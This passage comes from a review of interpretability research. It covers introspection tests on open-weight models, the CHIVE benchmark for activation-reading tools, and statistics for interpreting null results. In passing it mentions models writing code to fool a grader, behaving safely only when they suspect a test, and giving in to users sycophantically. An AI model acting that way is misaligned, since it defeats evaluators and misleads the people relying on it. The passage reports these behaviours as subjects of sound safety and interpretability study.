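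It also does not cover the treatment of unusable answers. The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unreadable. Counting unreadable answers as "no report" instead changes $d'$, a standardised measure of the difference between $H$ and $F$, from 0.004 to −0.122, with an interval from −0.134 to −0.109. That is about 2 percentage points of AUROC in the wrong direction, more than ten times the bound. The sign probably reverses because interventions made answers unreadable more often. In the set of trials that covered more layers, 14.4% of answers were unreadable with an intervention and 11.1% without. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports both analyses and accepts neither sign as evidence. Neither analysis suggests that the models can detect the interventions, but the claim of precision to a tenth of a percentage point holds only under the main analysis.

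### Could the test have shown a report?

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* defends its null result with a positive control and with probes that check whether the intervention left anything to report.

The positive control, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report this kind of intervention, answered correctly in all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials, with directions it had not seen in training. The prompt and scoring therefore work when a model's answers change. But such a strong control provides little evidence about whether the test would reveal a weak ability. A copy trained only until it answered correctly 55% of the time would have been a more demanding check.

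The linear probes classified trials as intervention or sham from the activations. At layer 16, they were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors on 48 test cases in either model, so the intervention left a trace that persisted into later layers.

However, changing a model's activations can easily leave a trace that a probe can detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine and trained a probe to find which. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). Even with random weights, before the model had learned anything, the probe reached 37.2%, compared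 with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The probes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore show that there was something to report, but not that the model could have used it.

### Signals outside the yes/no answer

Each model also stated how confident it was in its answer. In the smaller comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in all 94 usable intervention trials and all 96 usable sham trials, so its answers have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its average confidence was 0.62 with an intervention and 0.86 without. Using confidence to distinguish the two conditions gives an AUROC of 0.647 (interval 0.572 to 0.723).

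The yes/no answer masked this effect. The intervention changed something that Qwen could express, but not by enough to change its answer. A researcher who recorded only "yes" or "no" would have concluded that the intervention had no effect on the report.

The evidence for the effect is good but not overwhelming. The estimate was the largest of eight, one per model, and its interval treats 190 answers as independent although they come from 24 benchmark questions. If the repeated trials on each question added no information, the interval would be about twice as wide and would just reach 0.5. Lower confidence may also be a general result of disturbing the model. A researcher could check this by applying the same intervention and asking for the model's confidence in an unrelated answer, much as Lindsey did with yes/no questions.

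A second signal appears in the control trials of *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, in which the software applied a random perturbation instead of the targeted one. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of these trials, compared with 7% of targeted trials and 5% of sham trials. The paper interprets such differences as a response to disturbance, not as access to the altered component. That is reasonable for a claim about a particular component, but the model was asked whether its computation had changed, and it reported a change much more often with random perturbations than in sham trials. The higher rate could still reflect a bias towards "yes", which sham trials cannot reveal.

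### Scale, post-training or protocol

Scale is the simplest explanation for the conflicting results. Lindsey's two most capable models did best, though success did not closely follow capability among the others. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* leaves open whether models above 15 billion parameters would do better than those it tested. The failure on Llama-3.1-405B is weak evidence about whether scale is sufficient, because Lederman and Mahowald succeeded with the same model.

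The attempt on Llama led to the tentative conclusion that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the broader claim that the ability comes from post-training, but not only Anthropic's. It reports detection with no false positives in two non-Anthropic models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Using successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, it traces the ability to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. It measures the ability as the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is Youden's J for the model's own reports.

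| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning on example replies | −11.5 points |
| After preference training | +9.8 points |
| Preference training on shuffled pairs | +0.6 points |

Post-training can also hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts or inner states. In the same paper, removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%, but J still increased from 0.11 to 0.57. A model may therefore fail a yes/no test because it has learned not to claim that it has inner states.

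Post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because models can locate a perturbation without it. Several groups have replaced the yes/no question with a forced choice. They give the model several sentences, perturb its activations on one of them, and test whether it can identify which one. A general bias toward answering "yes" doesn't help in this task, and a model that always gives the same answer scores at chance.

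In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B both kinds of question. A shift towards "yes" explained all of the model's apparent success at yes/no detection, but the model could still locate the injection. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues used random noise or zeroed activations, which have no meaning that could suggest an answer. They also asked easy questions about the content of the sentences, which the models answered almost perfectly at moderate strengths, so the models were not simply choosing the perturbed sentence every time. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B before any post-training.

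| Work | Models | Forced choice | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One sentence of ten | 10% | Up to 88% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Four models, 8B to 32B | One sentence of two | 50% | About 80% to 100% |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base model | One sentence of nine | 11% | 89.6% (layer 0), 37.7% (layer 6) |

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could locate an injected concept more often than chance. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it, so the models were not merely detecting an out-of-place concept.

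These results make the protocol the best-supported explanation for much of the conflict. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested eight models, Llama-3.1-8B's yes/no answers had an AUROC of 0.482 over 56 pairs, but the same model located injections with up to 88% accuracy in the forced-choice test. The two tests also differ in where they intervened. Hahami and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance when they injected after the early layers, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* never intervened before layer 8.

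The answer format may also matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* required a fixed machine-readable reply and always took the most probable one, while Lindsey let the models answer freely and sampled their replies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, requiring a fixed format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same 7-billion-parameter models both kinds of question, with identical injections at early and middle layers, and recording the probability of each answer.

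## Do activation-reading tools help predict model behaviour?

In the introspection tests, a model had to describe its own activations. Researchers also build separate tools that read a model's activations to explain its behaviour. They can rarely check these explanations directly, because the true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether three such tools helped someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. A correct explanation should improve these predictions, but none of the tools did.

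### How CHIVE produces questions with known answers

The questions came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline run by language models. For the test, it started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
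3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit the target model answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same yes/no question to every answer.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

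Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as ground truth, not the investigator's explanations. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped those in between. They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when an agent reran the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

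### The three tools

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations included in its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that these models do at least as well as the best existing methods on model-auditing benchmarks.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the texts sometimes contain false details but that the theme is usually right. The tool also helped agents find out why a deliberately misaligned model was misaligned.

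The third tool was a sparse autoencoder. For each token that the predictor selected, it returned the 15 most active features with their descriptions.

All three tools were read-only because a predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one that could steer the model could approximate the experiment.

### Scores with and without the tools

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. With a tool, it could also make up to five calls before answering. The score is the AUROC for distinguishing true claims from false ones. These are the scores for Gemma's 1,294 claims:

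| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

All nine differences are negative, and both autoencoders clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. For Opus, the result was the same with two, five or ten calls per claim and with 16, 32 or 64 token positions per call. It also held for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no uplift either.

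### How large an uplift could the test have missed?

For Opus, the paired estimates of uplift were −0.005 for the oracle, −0.012 for the natural-language autoencoder and −0.005 for the sparse autoencoder. The table shows slightly smaller gaps for what seems to be the same setup. All the 95% intervals included zero, so if the natural-language autoencoder's interval is centred on its estimate, the standard error is at least 0.006.

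Another comparison in the study gives a rough upper limit on the standard error of a tool's uplift. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour, and over 1,497 claims its AUROC differed from that of Opus by −0.001, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.020. This implies a standard error of about 0.0105, which would be 0.011 with 1,294 claims. The standard error of a tool's uplift is probably smaller, because Opus with and without a tool should agree more than two different models do.

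Given these limits, the minimum detectable effect is between about 0.02 and 0.03. With the larger standard error, the intervals centred on −0.005 would extend up to about 0.017, so the data rule out an average uplift of more than about 0.02. An uplift of 0.02 would eliminate about a tenth of the cases in which Opus ranks a false claim above a true one.

The intervals could be too narrow, because up to four claims come from the same investigation. If the bootstrap resampled claims instead of investigations, and claims from one investigation carried no more information than a single claim, the correct standard error would be double the reported one. The data would then rule out only uplifts above about 0.04.

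It was possible to do somewhat better than reading the transcript. On the unfiltered claims, Qwen3-8B trained on CHIVE's experiments beat Opus by 0.015 (interval 0.002 to 0.027), and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, trained on experiments about itself, beat Opus by 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044). These results are an imperfect positive control because most of the advantage came from claims with vague mechanisms, which the main test excludes, and neither model clearly beat Opus on the filtered claims.

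### Could wrong labels have hidden an uplift?

With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, and a rate near 50%, the measured change has a standard error of about 13 points. If every claim with a measured change above 30 points had been labelled true, many labels would have been wrong. Dropping the borderline cases removes most of these errors. The table shows how often a claim would get each label if the yes/no classifier made no mistakes.

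| True rate before and after the edit | Labelled true | Dropped | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | under 0.1% | 25% | 75% |
| 65%, 35% | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| 75%, 25% | 56% | 44% | 0.1% |

If true changes were spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, roughly 4% of the "false" labels and under 1% of the "true" labels would be wrong. Rerunning the edits should have removed some of these errors. The classifier's own errors shrink each measured change to the true change multiplied by the classifier's J, so a few real changes of more than 30 points may also have been labelled false.

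With few answers per condition, noise can look like a large effect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE to make training data with only 10 answers per condition. At that sample size, a behaviour whose rate stayed at 50% would appear to change by 50 percentage points or more about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.01% of the time with 30 answers.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share labelled false that are really true. If mislabelled claims are no easier or harder to predict than others with the same true answer, then

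$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{real}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The predictor is scored against the same labels with and without a tool, so label errors multiply any real uplift by $1-a-b$, much as J scales down a difference between arms. With error rates of 1% and 4%, a real uplift of 0.030 would appear as about 0.029.

The observed scores also limit how inaccurate the labels can be. Even a perfect predictor would score only $1-(a+b)/2$ against faulty labels. Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, so $a+b$ is at most about 0.37, and at least 63% of any real uplift would appear in the measured scores. If the measured uplift is at most 0.02, the real uplift is therefore at most about 0.03, or about 0.06 if the standard error was also twice as large.

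If a tool must raise AUROC by at least 0.05 to be worth using for this task, the result is a bounded null under all but the most pessimistic combination of these assumptions. This finding applies to the average uplift for Opus, on edits that either clearly change a behaviour or clearly don't. Behaviours that occur in 30% to 49% of answers are underrepresented, because even an edit that eliminates such a behaviour cannot lower its rate by 50 points.

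### Wins and losses that cancel

The tools could change individual predictions even if their average uplift was zero. Karvonen and colleagues counted how often the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer, treating each probability as a yes or a no.

| | Edit changes the behaviour (682 claims) | Edit has no effect (612 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 16% | 10% |
| Changes towards "no effect" | 82% | 84% |
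| Accuracy without the tool | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 63% | 81% |

From these rounded figures, about 71 changes corrected a wrong answer and 99 spoiled a right one.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the null result to helpful outputs being offset by misleading or uninformative ones, and they give examples of both. In one example where the tool helped, Gemma claimed that an odd expression in some code prevented compiler optimisations. The expression was left over from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled code, and Opus at first expected Gemma's mistake to depend on the surrounding decompiler output. The tool's descriptions mentioned only compiler optimisation, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then raised its probability that the mistake would persist without that context from 0.25 to 0.72, and the mistake did persist.

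In another case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions at those tokens were about famous streamers. With these descriptions, Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change did matter.

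Karvonen and colleagues picked the examples by hand from earlier runs, so they don't show how common real wins are. The table doesn't show this either, because a predictor that became more sceptical of every claim, whatever the tool returned, would also lose accuracy on true claims and gain it on false ones, with no change in AUROC. Opus would probably change some answers even if it tried again without a tool, and a repeat run would measure how many.

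Opus may be treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in the autoencoder's output for only three, so the absence of an explicit link is very weak evidence against a claim. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so finding no clue should lower a 50% probability that a claim is true only to about 43%. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction changed AUROC by only 0.001.

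Hidden gains are useful only if someone can tell in advance where they will occur. If a tool raises the probability of the right answer by 20 points in half of all cases and lowers it by 20 in the rest, its average effect is zero. A researcher who could recognise the helpful half would gain 10 points overall by using the tool only there. She would have to find the rule on some claims and test it on others, since sorting claims by outcome will always produce a group of wins. One plausible rule is to use a tool when the transcript leaves the predictor unsure. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on 933 claims about the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B and still found no uplift.

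### Why the descriptions leave out causes

The training objective may be part of the problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related prediction. Replacing a description with one of a different activation increased the reconstruction error by about 24 degrees, but replacing it with a fluent rival containing a false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees. The true description gave a lower error than a rival with one false claim in 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. This result is unresolved because it is consistent with both chance and a 70% success rate.

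Activations may also contain little information about what a model would do under a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* because their improved autoencoders scored higher on most other measures but got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

Sood's audit in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* suggests that the autoencoder's texts contain some information that helps predict behaviour. Sood pressured two models to change their answers to survey questions. In one setting, a classifier trained on the texts predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with 0.992, but whether the pressure had changed the answer with only 0.601. A linear probe on the same activations beat the texts by 0.06 to 0.28 at predicting whether the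 answer had changed. The probe may have detected how uncertain the model was, which would help predict whether pressure worked without revealing what caused the change.

Sood also tested a language-model judge by planting a word in every text where the pressure had worked and in none of the others, and the judge missed it. The count of three explicit causal statements also came from a language-model judge. Karvonen and colleagues checked the outputs their judge flagged by hand, which catches false alarms but not misses, so the true count could be higher.

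### Deliberately noisy tool outputs

A researcher can find out whether an agent uses a tool's output by making the output worse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that ran experiments on parts of a language model and described what each part does. In one task, the agent studied a well-known circuit, a group of components that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could recite the published findings about this circuit, so it might have produced correct descriptions without using the tools.

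Haklay and colleagues replaced each tool result with

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}.$$

Accuracy hardly changed up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.7, then fell substantially, which shows that Claude did use the results. But similar scores don't imply equally good evidence, since accuracy stayed nearly the same before the fall while the evidence got much worse. Claude either fell back on memory or could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

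CHIVE's transcript-only baseline controls for memory and guessing, since the predictor has both with or without a tool. A further control could shuffle the outputs, so that the predictor sees descriptions from a different conversation. If the predictor did better with the right descriptions than with the shuffled ones, but no better than with the transcript alone, the outputs would contain useful information whose benefit is lost to distraction. If it did equally well with right and shuffled descriptions, it would be getting nothing from their content. The comparison would be most informative for Gemini, whose AUROC fell by 0.14 with the natural-language autoencoder.

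### From prompt edits to system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the safety-testing reports it publishes with new models. In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the null result may not apply to system cards. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer representations. System cards also often include claims about what a model believed, and they can focus on unusually specific outputs instead of average ones.

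One of the researchers gives another reason in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the summary. An investigator could find every cause in CHIVE by editing the prompt. The tools should be most useful where that is difficult, for example when a model avoids causing harm only because it suspects a test, and nobody can build a scenario realistic enough to check.

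These are good reasons to doubt that the bound applies to system cards, but they are not evidence that the tools work there. Claims about belief often imply a prediction too. For example, the claim that a model considered an action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it considered the action illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

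Another defence is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But there were only four cases, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

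It is unclear whether activation-reading tools help predict model behaviour when used as they are in system cards. Successes on deliberately altered models don't settle the question, because the training that alters a model can leave conspicuous traces that are absent from the prompt, and a tool can succeed just by finding them.

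## What each verdict implies for interpretability research

A bounded null justifies dropping a hypothesis for the model, task and readout tested. If the interval shows that ablating a feature changes flattery by less than 5 points, a developer who wants that model to flatter less can move on to another feature. She has learned much less about other models or other ways of measuring flattery. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored at about chance on yes/no questions about changes to its activations, but could often locate the same kind of change in a forced choice.

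A new layer or prompt format is worth trying if there is a specific reason to expect a different result, such as a failed positive control. Trying every layer until one works tends to produce false alarms.

### What to do about an unresolved result

The researcher can collect more data, find a better verifier, or record the answer as unknown. To choose which data to collect, she can list the quantities she could double, such as prompts or calls per response, and add up the variance terms that each quantity divides. Doubling a quantity removes half of its sum. She should double whichever one removes the most variance per dollar.

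The flattery experiment has a standard error of 5 points, so its variance is 25 squared points. Suppose a response and a judge call each cost one cent, and she has 400 responses across both arms.

| What she doubles | Extra cost | Variance removed, independent errors across calls | Variance removed, same errors on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per response | $4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Prompts | $8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

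Extra calls to the same judge are the better use of the budget if its errors are independent across calls, but they don't help if it repeats the same errors. A researcher can find out which is true by having the judge grade the same responses twice. If different judges disagree about the size of the effect, only adding more judges will reduce the uncertainty from that disagreement.

A better judge increases the measured effect. Raising J from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the responses needed per arm from 1,560 to 792, so it is worth paying up to about twice as much per graded response. If the problem is verifier bias, more data won't help, and the researcher needs a better verifier or human labels.

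If a researcher tests at 200 responses per arm, finds no significant effect, and tests again at 400, her false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 8%. Using a significance threshold of 0.029 for both tests keeps it at 5%.

Sometimes a researcher lacks the resources to settle the question, and the right verdict is "unknown", reported with the interval. Such results are still useful to others. Pooling eight flattery experiments with 17% power each would give about 80% power, but only if the researchers had published their estimates instead of writing "no effect". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into papers.

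### A detected signal still needs a causal test

A probe can detect a real signal that the model doesn't use. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models 568 trivia questions and challenged the answers in four ways, for example by citing an expert or expressing disappointment.

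For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activations when it held firm from those when it gave in, comparing only responses to the same question. They then measured how well the resulting direction predicted whether the model would give in on questions left out of the calculation. A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold from shuffled labels. They ablated the direction in three models and counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

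| Model | AUROC (shuffled threshold) | Switches before ablation | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (0.580) | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, 2.1] |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (0.602) | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, 4.8] |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (0.574) | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |

All three directions predicted capitulation better than the shuffled labels did, but ablation clearly changed behaviour only in Qwen-7B. Llama-8B is the best example of a signal without a matching effect, because its interval rules out a reduction of more than 2 points. The Qwen-1.5B result is unresolved. Aamir and Bin Adil also write that ablating its direction does nothing, but its interval includes a reduction larger than the one estimated for Qwen-7B. The two Qwen estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7.

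These effects are in measured points, based on grades from a language model judge. On 200 responses that one of the two researchers also graded, the judge marked 63 of 73 wrong answers as wrong, but also 14 of 92 correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.71. If J is the same in both arms, the bound for Llama rises to 2.8 real points and the estimated effect in Qwen-7B to 6.8. Those 200 responses came only from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, so J may differ for the larger models.

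The wording of the objections may explain part of the signal. Models faced each kind of objection only once per question, so whenever a model gave in to one objection and held firm against another on the same question, the objections were of different kinds. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this wording effect in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. A further check suggested that the directions did not mainly reflect the kind of objection.

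"Distinguishing Null Effects from Effects Hidden by Noise in Weak Verifier Signals" concludes that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters causally. Three models are too few to show this. If exactly one of three directions works, it will be the one with the best probe a third of the time by chance. Qwen-14B passed with an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a fourth case, but its ablation was postponed under a spending limit set in advance.

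The negative control was the ablation in Qwen-1.5B, but its wide interval makes it a weak control. Ablating random directions in Qwen-7B would better test whether the effect is specific to this direction.

### How much a non-significant result should change beliefs

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that ablation has a true 10-point effect, and otherwise it has none. After a non-significant result, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an effect as

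$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{power})}{\pi\,(1-\text{power}) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior probability and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, here 5%.

| Power | Probability of an effect after a non-significant result | After a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 47% | 77% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |

At 17% power, a non-significant result is almost no evidence against an effect. It would take about twelve independent results like this to lower a researcher's belief in the effect as much as one non-significant result at 80% power.

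Reporting a result only as "not significant" also discards information. Neither a gap of zero nor a gap of 5 points would be significant in the flattery experiment. But a gap of zero would lower the probability of an effect from 50% to 38%, while a gap of 5 points would raise it to 62%, because a real effect would produce a 5-point gap on average.

The power calculation assumes that the verifier can detect the effect. If there is a 30% chance that the judge cannot detect this kind of flattery, a non-significant result at a nominal 80% power leaves a 31% probability that the effect exists, compared with 17% if the judge can certainly detect it. A successful positive control removes most of the doubt about whether the judge can detect it.

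### Screening a thousand features

Most features are unrelated to flattery, so a prior of 50% is far too high for a screen. If a researcher tests 1,000 features and 50 have real effects, about 48 of the other 950 will be significant by chance at the 5% threshold.

| Power | Real hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real | Real effects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5 | 47.5 | 15% | 41.5 |
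| 80% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | 10 |

A false-discovery procedure limits the expected share of false hits. The standard one, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,q,$$

where $k$ is its rank and $q$ is the tolerated share. The researcher then reports that feature and all those ranked above it. With $q$ at 10%, the better-powered screen would report about 22 features, of which 20 would be real.

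The procedure cannot make up for low power. About four times in five, the weaker screen would return no hits, and when it did return some, about half would be false. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which is an average over all screens and counts an empty list as having no false discoveries.

Verifier bias can also make irrelevant features look important. If the judge scores warmth as flattery and most ablations make the model colder, many features unrelated to flattery will have small p-values. Comparing each feature's ablation with ablations of random directions helps, because those share much of the same bias.

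Features and other components are often correlated, and shuffling the labels accounts for that. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned between 336 and 1,920 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in each model. They repeatedly shuffled the labels, recorded the best head's score each time, and required heads scored on the real labels to beat the 95th percentile of those scores. This test is stricter than false-discovery control because it limits the chance of even one false hit. In Qwen-0.5B, the best head had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.742, but the threshold was also 0.742.

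#### Shrinking the top results

The largest estimates in a screen are usually too large, even after the researcher has removed most of the false hits. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, her best guess for a feature is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2} \times \text{estimate}.$$

In the flattery experiment, the corrected standard error is 10 points. If $\tau$ is 5, the shrinkage factor is 0.2, and an estimate of 25 points shrinks to 5. She can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting $SE^2$ from the variance of all the estimates, so she has to keep the small ones too.

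Shrinkage can also change the ranking. A second feature with an estimate of 12 points and a standard error of 5 shrinks only to 6, so it should rank above the first. Without shrinkage, the noisiest measurements tend to rank highest.

The formula is only approximate when most effects are exactly zero. In that case, moderate estimates should shrink almost to zero, and the largest ones should shrink much less.

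Aamir and Bin Adil first compared two kinds of objection using one wording of each, and found the largest difference in Llama-1B, with an odds ratio of 4.0. When they used five wordings of each kind, the ratio fell to 0.86, which is not distinguishable from 1. They attribute the drop to the original wording, but the largest of several noisy estimates would be expected to fall when remeasured anyway.

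### DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. They hoped that a classifier using only a few autoencoder features would pick up fewer accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, and so work better on new jailbreaks.

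The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations reconstructed by the autoencoders, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded relevant information.

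The autoencoders did clearly worse than the baseline, so noise was not hiding an advantage. But the baseline was so close to its ceiling that the autoencoders could have beaten it only by a small margin. The experiment could only show whether they came close to the baseline, which they did not.

Smith and colleagues did not consider this result sufficient on its own and also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). How much several failures should count depends on how often each test would have succeeded if the method were useful. For example, a method might start with a 50% probability of being useful and then fail four independent tests, each of which a useless method would pass 5% of the time. The probability that it is useful falls to 7% if a useful method would pass each test half the time, but only to 37% if a useful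 method would pass each test 17% of the time.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected on roughly these grounds, arguing that even if sparse autoencoders decomposed activations perfectly, classifiers built on a few features might not generalise better than ordinary probes. He also thought that when a simple baseline wins, researchers should often lower their expectations of interpretability in general, not just of autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many results, and that a method which found the right concepts should at least have performed nearly as well as the probe.

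Both points have merit, but the failures were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of the probing studies DeepMind cited, shares two authors with DeepMind's announcement. The cited steering benchmark, AxBench, used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, the same collection DeepMind used in its experiment, so a flaw in that collection could have affected both results.

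#### What has happened since

Later evidence has been mixed. In the steering case, much of the problem came from the features' descriptions. *Steering LLMs?* replaced the original descriptions, written by a language model, with tags that people had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the sites, steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, though still worse than prompting. Because only the best matches were kept, this shows that some features steer well but doesn't show that typical ones do. AxBench's negative result therefore applied to the features as it had labelled and used them.

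The benchmarks that guide work on autoencoders are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the metrics in SAEBench, the standard suite, five times each on one autoencoder. On one metric, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them. Chanin then trained four variants of one design, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Some real improvements to autoencoders may therefore have gone unnoticed.

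CHIVE found that an autoencoder's feature descriptions did not help predict how a model would respond to edited prompts. Predicting these responses is closer to the tools' intended use than classifying harmful requests is.

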